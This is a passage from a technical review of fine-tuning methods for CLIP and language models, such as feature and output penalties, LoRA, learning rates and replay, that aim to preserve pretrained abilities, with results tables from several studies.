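LDIFS also fitted the new tasks about as well as full fine-tuning. On ImageNet it scored 82.1%, against 82.0% for full fine-tuning and 80.9% for L2-SP. In the satellite-image runs, LDIFS moved the weights further than L2-SP did but changed the features less, which supports measuring distance in features.

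Morelli and colleagues refined this approach with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites a list of features as a longer list of mostly zeros. Each nonzero entry tends to match a recognizable concept. Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the task loss:

λ₁‖Δr − WΔs‖² + λ₂ · (average size of the concepts that were zero before fine-tuning)

Here Δr is the change in CLIP's features, Δs is the change in the concept list, and W turns concepts back into features. One term keeps the changes within what the autoencoder can express, and the other discourages new concepts. The model can still reweight existing concepts. For example, it can correct a fire truck it had misclassified as a pickup truck by strengthening "ladder" and weakening "red paint".

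### Holding the outputs close, and on which inputs

A KL penalty compares the outputs of the two models:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · average over x in R of KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x))

Here p₀ is the output distribution of the reference model, and p_θ is that of the model being trained. R is a set of inputs, which need no labels because the reference model supplies the targets. Training one model to match another's outputs is called distillation, and here the reference model is the teacher. Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a similar KL penalty.

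The quadratic example shows why the choice of R matters. For small changes, an output penalty adds a term (λc/2)(θ − θ₀)², where c is the curvature measured on the inputs in R. The solution becomes

θ = (hθ₁ + λcθ₀)/(h + λc)

L2-SP corresponds to c = 1 in every direction. If R is the fine-tuning data, then c = h and the weights move the same fraction, 1/(1 + λ), in every direction. The penalty is then weakest in the directions that the fine-tuning data hardly use, where other inputs may need protection. Suppose a broader set of inputs gives c = 5 in both directions.

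| Method | Movement where h = 9 | Movement where h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| L2-SP, λ = 1 | 90% | 9% |
| Output penalty on the fine-tuning inputs, λ = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Output penalty on broader inputs, λ = 1 | 64% | 2% |

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this choice on CLIP in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned it on 11 tasks in sequence and measured its accuracy on the tasks it had not yet been trained on. Because CLIP scores each image against a list of texts, they could vary the images and the texts separately. Without any penalty, accuracy on future tasks was 44.6%.

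With ImageNet images, accuracy was 51.8% when the texts were the current task's class names and 58.9% when they were 13,000 varied sentences. Even 1,000 random sentences gave 58.7%. The choice of images mattered less. With ImageNet class names as texts, accuracy was 56.7% using the current task's images and 56.8% using ImageNet's. If the texts name only flower species, for example, the penalty doesn't measure whether CLIP can still tell a truck from a boat.

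*Select and Distill* (2024) also compared methods, averaging results over eight task sequences. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell by 21.4 points with plain fine-tuning, 11.3 with an older method that compares outputs on the current task's data, and 3.1 with the method of Zheng and colleagues. That last method also uses the original CLIP as its teacher throughout and averages weights during training, so its smaller drop cannot be attributed to the inputs alone.

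Mukhoti and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that fine-tuning inputs can be sufficient. They applied LDIFS only to satellite images, but the features of traffic signs and everyday objects also stayed close to the originals. The two findings are compatible because a feature penalty compares long lists of numbers from several layers for every image, whereas an output penalty with ten class names compares only ten probabilities.

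### A reference model that moves

Penalizing distance from a fixed reference model always pulls the model back, even where the task requires it to change. Some methods instead use a running average of the model's own weights as the reference, or teacher. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this teacher soon becomes nearly identical to the model, so the penalty fades. Their teacher averages all the weights visited so far, emphasizing those from the start and end of training. The KL divergence between teacher and model stayed higher throughout training than it did with a running average.

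The theory behind TRACER assumes a linear image encoder and a fixed text side. Under these assumptions, distillation toward the pretrained model on the fine-tuning inputs gives the same weights as interpolation with α = 1/(1 + λ). With the averaged teacher, the model provably converges to the best solution for the task in the directions that the training data cover. Fine-tuning leaves the other directions unchanged in this setting, so the end point is the same as with no penalty. The theory therefore cannot explain why TRACER generalizes better. The advantage must come from stopping before convergence or from the nonlinearity of real networks.

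### Recent results on CLIP

Three recent studies fine-tuned the same CLIP design on ImageNet. The last column shows average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet Sketch. All figures are percentages.

| Study | Method | Held close | ImageNet | Shifted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | Pretrained CLIP | | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| | Full fine-tuning | nothing | 82.8 | 57.1 |
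| | L2-SP | weights | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| | Distillation, fixed teacher | outputs | 82.1 | 59.6 |
| | TRACER | features and outputs | 82.8 | 65.5 |
| Morelli and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | nothing | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| | Weight interpolation | | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| | L2 penalty on final features | features | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| | SAE-FT | features | 82.9 | 64.6 |
| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | nothing | 83.7 | 56.5 |
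| | Mixout | weights | 82.7 | 54.4 |
| | GMixout | weights | 82.8 | 60.7 |

The full fine-tuning baselines differ by up to 2.6 points between studies, so small gaps across studies mean little. Relative to the baseline in the same study, L2-SP gained only 0.3 points on shifted data, while a plain L2 penalty on the final features gained 5.4. L2-SP also left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that its penalty was too weak to constrain the model much and that a stronger one might have done better.

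The sparse autoencoder improved on the plain feature penalty by only 0.1 points, and Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that its main benefit is control over which concepts change. TRACER scored almost six points above distillation from a fixed teacher, but it also combines four distillation losses, so its moving teacher may not account for the whole gap.

### Is closeness what preserves generalization?

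Some evidence fits the idea that losing pretrained structure harms generalization. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) measured how much of a robot control model's pretrained semantic structure survived during fine-tuning. Across six checkpoints, this measure ranked the checkpoints almost exactly as their success on out-of-distribution tasks did (rank correlation 0.943), while in-distribution success kept rising. But six checkpoints from one training run cannot show that the lost structure caused the out-of-distribution failures.

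The CLIP results show that staying closer to the pretrained model does not always improve robustness. In tests by Morelli and colleagues, the plain feature penalty and weight interpolation had nearly equal accuracy on shifted data, although their CKA similarities to the pretrained features were 1.00 and 0.83. Full fine-tuning, with a similarity of 0.40, did much worse. Avoiding large drift seems to matter, but eliminating the remaining drift gains little.

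*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) tested more directly whether staying close to the pretrained model preserves its generalization. The study used vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use "attention" to decide which patches each one draws information from. Ponnock trained small networks from random weights while making them copy a pretrained network's attention. Their attention ended up 97 times closer to the pretrained network's, measured by KL divergence, than a fine-tuned network's was, but they were no more robust. Robustness, measured as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, was 44% to 48% for the networks that copied attention and 49% to 50% for the fine-tuned ones.

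Much of that gap came from stopping the copiers early. Training them for the full schedule raised their robustness to about 49% but hardly changed the structure of their attention.

Ponnock also changed the attention directly with a penalty that made different patches attend to different places. At its strongest, the penalty shifted this difference between patches by about half the gap between the copiers and the fine-tuned networks. At equal ID accuracy, the average change in robustness stayed within one percentage point at every penalty strength, with no trend. With three runs per setting, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, and the penalty could push attention in only one direction.

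The copiers learned their own features from scratch, so the study does not test methods like LDIFS. It shows that a model can match one visible part of a pretrained network almost perfectly without being more robust than a model that has drifted. Ponnock's interpretation that robustness depends on the features fits the CLIP results, but it remains an inference because the experiment did not manipulate the features.

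Staying close to the pretrained model also helps less reliably when that model does poorly on the task. In Morelli and colleagues' tests on wildlife photographs from new locations, pretrained CLIP had an F1 score of 11.0, and full fine-tuning raised it to 35.6. The plain feature penalty reached 34.7 and SAE-FT 38.1, although SAE-FT's score varied by 1.6 between runs. On satellite images, where the pretrained model was also poor, both penalties scored 42.8% in the worst region, compared with 40.2% for full fine-tuning. SAE-FT may have done better on the wildlife data because it can reweight existing concepts, and that task required more change.

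## Does updating only part of a model protect the rest?

Proximity regularizers let every parameter move but penalize distance from the pretrained weights. Other methods freeze most of the model and train only a small part of it or a small addition to it, with linear probing as the extreme case. Developers use these methods mainly to save memory, but many also expect them to preserve what the model already knows. In language models, LoRA, the most popular of these methods, often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning at the usual settings, but full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate can do as well or better.

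### Four ways to train less

Adapters, in the original sense, are small trainable layers inserted between frozen ones. Prompt tuning keeps every weight frozen and learns a few extra input vectors, which go in front of the user's text like additional words. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Tu Vu and colleagues in which prompt tuning reduced forgetting as multilingual models learned to summarize across languages.

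Surgical fine-tuning trains a chosen block of layers and freezes the rest. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that training a small block could beat full fine-tuning on a range of shifts, and that the best block was not always at the end of the network. For example, if new photographs are blurry but show the same objects, the first layers may need to change while the later ones already suit the task. Choosing the layers with the largest gradients relative to their weights also beat full fine-tuning. These comparisons measured accuracy on the data the model was adapting to, so they do not show whether the model kept its other abilities.

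LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W_new = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is usually between 8 and 64. B starts at zero, so training starts exactly at the pretrained model. Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant, α/r.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers for it, or 0.8% as many. At rank 256, it trains 12.5% as many. After training, the developer can add the update BA to the original weights W, so unlike adapters, LoRA adds no computation when the model runs.

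### Few trained parameters can still change a lot

Changing few parameters does not guarantee that a model's behavior will change little. In LoRA, which adds a low-rank matrix BA to a weight matrix, the rank limits the number of directions in which the weights can change, but not the size of the change. For example, if A = (1, 1, 1) and B is a column of three 5s, LoRA has trained only six numbers, but BA adds 5 to all nine entries of a 3 × 3 weight matrix. Multiplying B by 10 makes the change ten times larger and leaves the rank at 1.

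Freezing a parameter does not protect the outputs that depend on it, either. In the worked example of feature distortion, b₂ never changed, but the prediction that relied on it was wrong because the head had settled at the wrong value. Low-rank fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data can also cause broad misbehavior. Conversely, full fine-tuning with a tiny learning rate changes every parameter but hardly affects behavior.

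Whether LoRA preserves behavior therefore has to be tested experimentally. The survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports evidence that instruction tuning with LoRA shifts a model's next-word probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, and that the shift occurs mostly in places such as the start of a sentence.

### Less learned, less forgotten

Biderman and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on code or math, using either up to 20 billion tokens (word pieces) of raw text or a much smaller set of questions with answers. They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

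Their score for retained abilities is the average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene), WinoGrande (working out who or what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The table shows scores after 20 billion tokens in the raw-text rows and after four passes through the data in the question-and-answer rows.

| Training data | Score | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
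|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | new skill | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| | retained abilities | 0.635 | 0.626 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Code, questions and answers | new skill | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.498 | 0.470 |
| | retained abilities | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.631 | 0.512 |
| Math, raw text | new skill | 0.158 | 0.163 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| | retained abilities | 0.637 | 0.627 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Math, questions and answers | new skill | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.625 | 0.642 |
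| | retained abilities | 0.616 | 0.608 | 0.599 | 0.590 |

On code, full fine-tuning caused far more forgetting than LoRA at any rank. The gap persisted with longer training. After 16 passes through the coding questions, full fine-tuning scored 0.414 on retained abilities and rank-64 LoRA scored 0.509. On math, rank-256 LoRA caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning and learned less.

In most rows, higher-rank LoRA learns more and forgets more, which fits the idea that LoRA forgets less because it learns less. The main exception is the coding questions, where rank-256 LoRA matched the best score of full fine-tuning and forgot much less. The standard regularizers weight decay and dropout did not reduce forgetting on the same data.

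The retained-abilities score may miss some of the damage because the test behind it never requires the model to write anything. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned another 7-billion-parameter model and found that its multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Most of the loss was in tasks that require a written answer, such as coding, mathematics and following instructions.

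### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model than Llama-2, on six text classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy. LoRA still raised the loss on a sample of RoBERTa's pretraining text by less than full fine-tuning did.

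Shuttleworth and colleagues then examined how the weights had changed. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, each of which maps an input direction v to an output direction u with strength σ. The directions with the largest strengths have the most influence on what the matrix does. Full fine-tuning adjusted these dominant directions slightly, while LoRA often added new ones, which they call intruder dimensions. A direction counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity to every pretrained direction is below a threshold. A new direction can meet this condition because a matrix has so many pretrained directions. With 4,096 perpendicular ones, its similarity to each can be only 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

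The first training step helps explain where intruders come from. Full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG, where G is the gradient for the matrix and η is the learning rate. LoRA changes W by −η(α/r)²GAᵀA, which projects the gradient onto the few random directions in A. Intruders became rarer at high ranks, and a rank-2048 model trained on math had none among its dominant directions.

Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and training lengths, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.971 with forgetting, measured as loss on pretraining text, but no significant correlation with task accuracy. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

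To test for causation, the team shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix after training:

W_new = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here ΔW is the change from fine-tuning. Setting λ = 1 leaves the intruder unchanged, and λ = 0 removes it. The operation resembles weight interpolation along a single direction.

| Model and task | λ | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, rank 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
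| Llama-2, math, rank 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2, math, rank 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |

Shrinking a neighboring pretrained direction instead made forgetting worse, so the benefit depends on which strong direction is shrunk. The last row shows that the correction can substantially reduce performance on the new task at low rank, where the intruders carry more of the new skill.

Intruder dimensions also accumulate over successive fine-tuning tasks. In RoBERTa models trained on six tasks in sequence, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest LoRA ranks.

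### Rank and how evenly LoRA uses it

In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) trained a small language model on a mixture of math, translation and Hausa instructions. They changed only one matrix per layer and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Method | Perplexity on training mixture | Perplexity on general wiki text |
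|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 6.10 | 13.6 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 4.38 | 15.5 |
| LoRA, rank 896 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA, rank 896, with a penalty for uneven changes | 4.53 | 14.7 |
| Full fine-tuning of the same matrices | 5.64 | 16.6 |
| Three methods with far fewer parameters | 9.7–11.5 | 13.0–13.2 |

The methods with the fewest trained parameters forgot the least of the wiki text, but only because they barely learned the mixture. At rank 896, the maximum for these matrices, LoRA can represent any change that full fine-tuning can, but it forgot more than full fine-tuning, although it also fitted the mixture better.

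Ordinary LoRA concentrates its change in a few directions even when it has many available. The penalty is meant to counter this by rewarding a higher effective rank, which Sawada and Goyal measure as (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, where the σ are the strengths of the directions in BA. For example, strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give 121/83, or about 1.5, while three equal strengths give 3. The penalty improved both columns at rank 896, but capping the size of the change worked nearly as well, so the benefit may come from smaller changes rather than more even ones.

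Their results also complicate the intruder explanation. Using a stricter similarity test on all directions, they found that unfamiliar directions held 96% of the total strength after LoRA and 94% after full fine-tuning. With the penalty, the share was 97%, even though forgetting fell sharply. Intruders may explain why one LoRA run causes more forgetting than another, but this measure doesn't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning.

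### Learning rate

LoRA is sensitive to the learning rate, and the best rate for learning can be bad for retention. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's scores on coding and math questions kept improving as the rate rose, until training became unstable. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw the most intruders at these high rates. In a study of classifiers for unsafe prompts, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA scored 82.6% and full fine-tuning 84.6% at preset rates. But LoRA's score was 3.4 points below what it reached at its best rate, while full fine-tuning's was only 0.2 below, so poor tuning could account for the whole gap.

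Full fine-tuning also forgets less at lower learning rates, even when it learns as much. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on conversations and compared runs at the same training loss. Higher rates moved the features further and gave lower scores on six tests of general ability, which they treat as out-of-distribution because the tests differ from the conversations.

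They trace this to the first steps of training, where feature drift grows in proportion to the step size but the loss falls with diminishing returns. If a step of size s lowers the loss from 1 to (1 − s)², a step of 0.5 removes 0.75 of the loss, while a step of 1 removes all of it but causes twice the drift. Smaller steps therefore make the same progress with less drift.

On a tool-use task, Joshi and colleagues found that a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.0 point lower than the best run but kept 9.3 points more on other abilities. Lower learning rates were not always enough to avoid a large tradeoff. On bar exam questions, full fine-tuning gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points on other abilities. When they limited that loss to 3 points, the gain fell to 7.3 points.

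### Structure, or just less learning?

Full fine-tuning can reach any set of weights that LoRA can, so LoRA's structure can help only by steering training toward better solutions than full fine-tuning would find. Matched accuracy, as in the RoBERTa experiments, is evidence of such steering, but those comparisons used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across a range of learning rates and training lengths. They fine-tuned GPT-2-small on math, instructions and code, and Llama-2-7B on math. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that forgot less and learned at least as much, provided full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. Among LoRA models, higher ranks generally gave better trade-offs. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for learning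 the new task, they reproduced the pattern Biderman and colleagues reported.

A model that learns less during fine-tuning doesn't necessarily forget less. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned it on math. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning.

The evidence suggests that LoRA's structure does not itself preserve generalization. LoRA often limits the damage when developers tune only for the new task, but gentler full fine-tuning can do as well or better. The strongest remaining case for LoRA is code on larger models. Rank-256 LoRA had its clearest win on coding questions with Llama-2, and Liu and colleagues tested code only on the much smaller GPT-2. They also measured forgetting of general text, not accuracy on shifted versions of the new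 task. On shifted image data, training a random tenth of CLIP's weights beat full fine-tuning, but that method is not low-rank.

Finding the run that forgets less requires testing the old abilities directly. Joshi and colleagues found that neither how far the parameters had moved nor how the training loss fell distinguished runs that forgot badly from runs that did not. However, testing only three of their nine ability categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led them to the same settings as testing all nine, on every task they tried.

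## What does mixing pretraining data or objectives into fine-tuning achieve?

Methods such as LoRA restrict how the weights can change. A developer can instead let every weight change and make fine-tuning more like pretraining, either by keeping the pretraining loss or by mixing pretraining data into the new data (called replay). Both can improve results on the new task and limit the damage to the model's other abilities. But replay reliably protects an ability only if the replayed data include examples that use it.

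### Keeping CLIP's pretraining loss

CLIP learned to match images with captions, but standard fine-tuning trains it to sort images into a fixed list of classes, using a separate head and the cross-entropy loss. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, kept the original loss. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a lemon" and trains on batches of B image-caption pairs. It minimizes

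L = −Σᵢ log [exp(fᵢ·gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·gⱼ)] − Σᵢ log [exp(fᵢ·gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ·gᵢ)]

Here fᵢ is the list of features for image i and gᵢ is the list for its caption, both scaled to length 1. The first sum rewards the model for picking each image's caption out of the batch, and the second for picking each caption's image. Training updates both the image network and the text network.

After training with FLYP, the user builds the classification head by running the class captions through the updated text network, as in zero-shot CLIP. Standard fine-tuning can move each class's weights independently, even if the head was initialized from the captions. Under FLYP, those weights change only through the text network, which all the classes share, so the head still reflects which class names are close in meaning.

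Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on the five shifted sets. The last two columns show the scores after weight interpolation, with α chosen by ImageNet validation accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted mean | ImageNet, interpolated | Shifted mean, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 58.7 | | |
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
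| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 | 82.2 | 58.9 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

FLYP beat full fine-tuning by 5.4 points on the shifted sets. It matched LP-FT on those sets, with slightly higher ImageNet accuracy, and beat it there only after interpolation. Outside ImageNet, FLYP's gains over full fine-tuning were smaller, at 0.6 points on wildlife photographs from new cameras and 2.1 points on the worst region of the satellite images.

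### Does the match with pretraining explain the gain?

Goyal and colleagues changed one part of FLYP at a time. Replacing the contrastive loss with cross-entropy, while still computing the head from the text network and updating both networks, lowered scores on the wildlife data by 2 points ID and 0.6 OOD, and did much worse on ImageNet. Freezing the text network lowered the wildlife scores by 2.5 points ID and 1.3 OOD. Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference.

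Surprisingly, correcting a flaw in FLYP's loss lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. For each image, the loss counts every caption in the batch except the image's own as wrong, even captions that name the same class. On a medical dataset with two classes, a batch of 256 images contains about 128 copies of each caption, so the model can give an image's own copy a probability of at most about 1/128. The image-to-caption loss therefore cannot fall below about ln 128, or 4.9, per image.

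Goyal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best when it matches pretraining exactly, though they leave the reason open. They tested only CLIP models, so their results cannot fully rule out a simpler explanation, that the contrastive loss is a good way to fine-tune image-text models whatever loss they were pretrained with. Testing this would require models pretrained with a different loss.

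### The extension to adversarial robustness

FLYP keeps the pretraining loss but not the pretraining data, since its captions only name the task's classes. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pretraining loss and data similar to the pretraining data to make CLIP resist adversarial attacks. Earlier methods altered ImageNet photographs to fool the model and trained it to classify them correctly. The paper's method, AdvFLYP, instead uses a million captioned images from the web as a stand-in for CLIP's private data. It alters each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range to maximize the contrastive loss, then trains the image network to match the altered images with their captions.

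The table shows average accuracy on 14 other datasets, in percent. The column for attacked images averages three kinds of attack.

| Method | Attacked images | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2.4 | 62.0 |
| Cross-entropy on ImageNet | 33.0 | 51.4 |
| Cross-entropy with a KL penalty toward the original CLIP | 34.9 | 54.3 |
| AdvFLYP | 35.6 | 54.3 |
| AdvFLYP with feature and output penalties | 38.4 | 55.8 |

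Even the best AdvFLYP model lost six points of accuracy on unaltered images. The feature penalty alone raised accuracy on these images to 57.5% and hardly affected resistance to attack, while the output penalty mainly improved resistance.

Both the training data and the loss mattered. The original FLYP recipe did no better than the earlier methods when Xing and colleagues applied it to altered ImageNet photographs. Writing a varied caption for each ImageNet photograph helped, but less than using web images and their captions.

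### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

The best-known early example of replay in alignment training for language models is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies written by people, trained a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, and then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to raise the predicted reward. The PPO step lowered scores on several standard language tests, a loss they call an alignment tax.

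Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds pretraining text to the reinforcement learning objective. The model maximizes

average over replies of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ · average over pretraining text of [log π(x)]

Here r is the reward for reply y to prompt x, π is the model being trained, and π_SFT is the model before reinforcement learning. The β term is a KL penalty, and the γ term rewards the model for predicting pretraining text. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for each reply, which doubled the training time.

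The table gives results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. Every prompt included a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading comprehension with reasoning steps (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
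| TruthfulQA (% truthful and informative) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Replay recovered most of the loss on the first four tests, and human raters liked the replies about as much as before. It recovered less when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2.

A stronger KL penalty did not replace the replayed pretraining text. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its usual value without restoring the reading scores, and the reward fell sharply. The KL term compares the models only on replies to customers' prompts, while the replayed text covers much of what GPT-3 had learned. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that an output penalty on CLIP works better with varied texts than with the task's own class names.

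On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, reinforcement learning tripled GPT-3's score, but adding replay reversed some of that gain. When the prompt also instructed the model to answer only when certain, replay lowered the score from 58.8% to 31.5%. This is probably because web text repeats the same misconceptions, so a model that predicts it well keeps some habits that alignment training is meant to remove.

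### Replay can also improve the new task

Developers usually replay pretraining data during fine-tuning to prevent forgetting, and they expect it to somewhat reduce performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay can instead improve it. They trained language models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, mostly general web text. Only 4 million distinct tokens came from the target domain, which was math, code or instruction following.

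Standard fine-tuning trains on all the web text first, then repeatedly on the target data alone. With replay, a fraction ρ of the steps in the second stage use fresh web text. For example, if the target data take 100 steps, ρ = 0.75 adds 300 steps of web text, for a total of 400. Kotha and Liang shortened the first stage to match, so every run used equal compute.

They measured success by the loss on unseen target text, since the models were too small to beat chance on ordinary tests. A small drop in loss is hard to interpret, so they converted it into data efficiency. They trained a series of reference models on 4 to 64 million target tokens and fitted a curve of loss against the amount of data. Suppose that on this curve a loss of 2.0 takes 6 million tokens and a loss of 1.9 takes 9 million. If standard fine-tuning reaches 2.0 and replay reaches 1.9, replay's data efficiency is 9/6 = 1.5,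 meaning standard fine-tuning would need about 1.5 times as much target data to do as well.

| Target data | Replay, against standard fine-tuning | Better learning-rate schedule, against standard fine-tuning | Replay, against the better schedule | Best mix of replay and early target data, against the better schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.87× | 2.77× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
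| Math | 1.49× | 6.37× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| Code | 1.09× | 9.92× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

Replay improved the loss in every domain, and most for instruction following, whose text most resembles web text. (One figure caption gives the 1.87 for math, but the main text gives it for instruction following.) In the published comparison, the benefit held for models with up to four times as many parameters.

The learning-rate schedule mattered more than replay. The better schedule treats pretraining and fine-tuning as one run, keeps the learning rate high until the last tenth of training, and does not reset the optimizer when training switches to the target data. A developer who starts from a finished public model cannot use this schedule because the learning rate has already fallen to zero, so Kotha and Liang ask model makers to release checkpoints from before that drop.

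### When replay stops helping

The last column of the table shows results with some target data included in pretraining. This produced gains in math and instruction following that replay alone could not provide, while replay was enough for code.

Early exposure to the target data also makes replay less useful. Choosing the right ρ was critical when the code model saw none of its target data in the first stage, but once it saw 75% of that data there, replay no longer helped and could hurt. The other two domains showed a similar trend.

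Kotha and Liang tested this prediction on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. Their first task was web navigation, learned from recorded human demonstrations. Accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and mixing in general instruction-following data, as a stand-in for the previous training stage, raised it by up to 4.5%. This worked better than mixing in demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset, so extra practice at similar tasks does not fully explain the benefit.

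The second task was learning Basque, which makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. After training on 200 million Basque tokens, accuracy on a Basque commonsense reasoning test was up to 2% higher with replay of general web text. These runs kept the amount of target data fixed, so replay added training steps, and at ρ = 0.75 fine-tuning takes four times as long.

### Why would unrelated text help?

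Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay might help. At the start of fine-tuning, the training loss jumps sharply, and replay might soften the jump or leave more steps to recover from it. Replay might also prevent the model from fitting noise in a small dataset.

A linear model with 400 weights illustrates the second idea. Pretraining finds one set of weights, and the new task needs slightly different ones. With fewer than 400 noisy examples of the new task, the model can fit every example exactly, noise included, and ends up with a large error. Adding pretraining examples reduces the error because the model can no longer fit the noise as freely.

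In this model, however, L2-SP, a penalty on the size of the weight change, did much better than replay. In the language models, Kotha and Liang found that ordinary weight decay did less than replay. A well-tuned L2-SP penalty might do more, but they did not report testing one.

### When the pretraining data are secret

Most companies do not publish their pretraining data. A language model can make a substitute, because it learned to produce text like the text it trained on. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, give it only the marker that begins a document, and let it write. Fine-tuning then minimizes

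L_total = L_task + λL_replay

They tried two versions of L_replay. One is the usual next-token loss, which treats each word in the replayed text as the correct answer. The other is the KL divergence from the frozen copy's predictions to the new model's. If the frozen copy gives "river" 60% and "road" 40% as the next word, the KL version trains the new model to keep both probabilities, while the next-token version trains it on whichever word appears in the text. On text the frozen copy wrote, the two have the same gradient on average, but the next-token version is noisier.

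In a small test, a model learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition, one after the other. With ordinary training, it lost each skill as it learned the next. When it also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself, it kept all the skills.

They also fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The model had already been trained as a chat assistant, but when given only the opening marker, it still wrote text like its pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial or a retelling of Cinderella. A KL penalty on these samples almost eliminated forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on public pretraining data from a different model, OLMo 3. Using the next-token loss on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning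 with no replay. They attribute this to the next-token loss teaching the model a new distribution of text, while the KL penalty only penalizes changes to its predictions.

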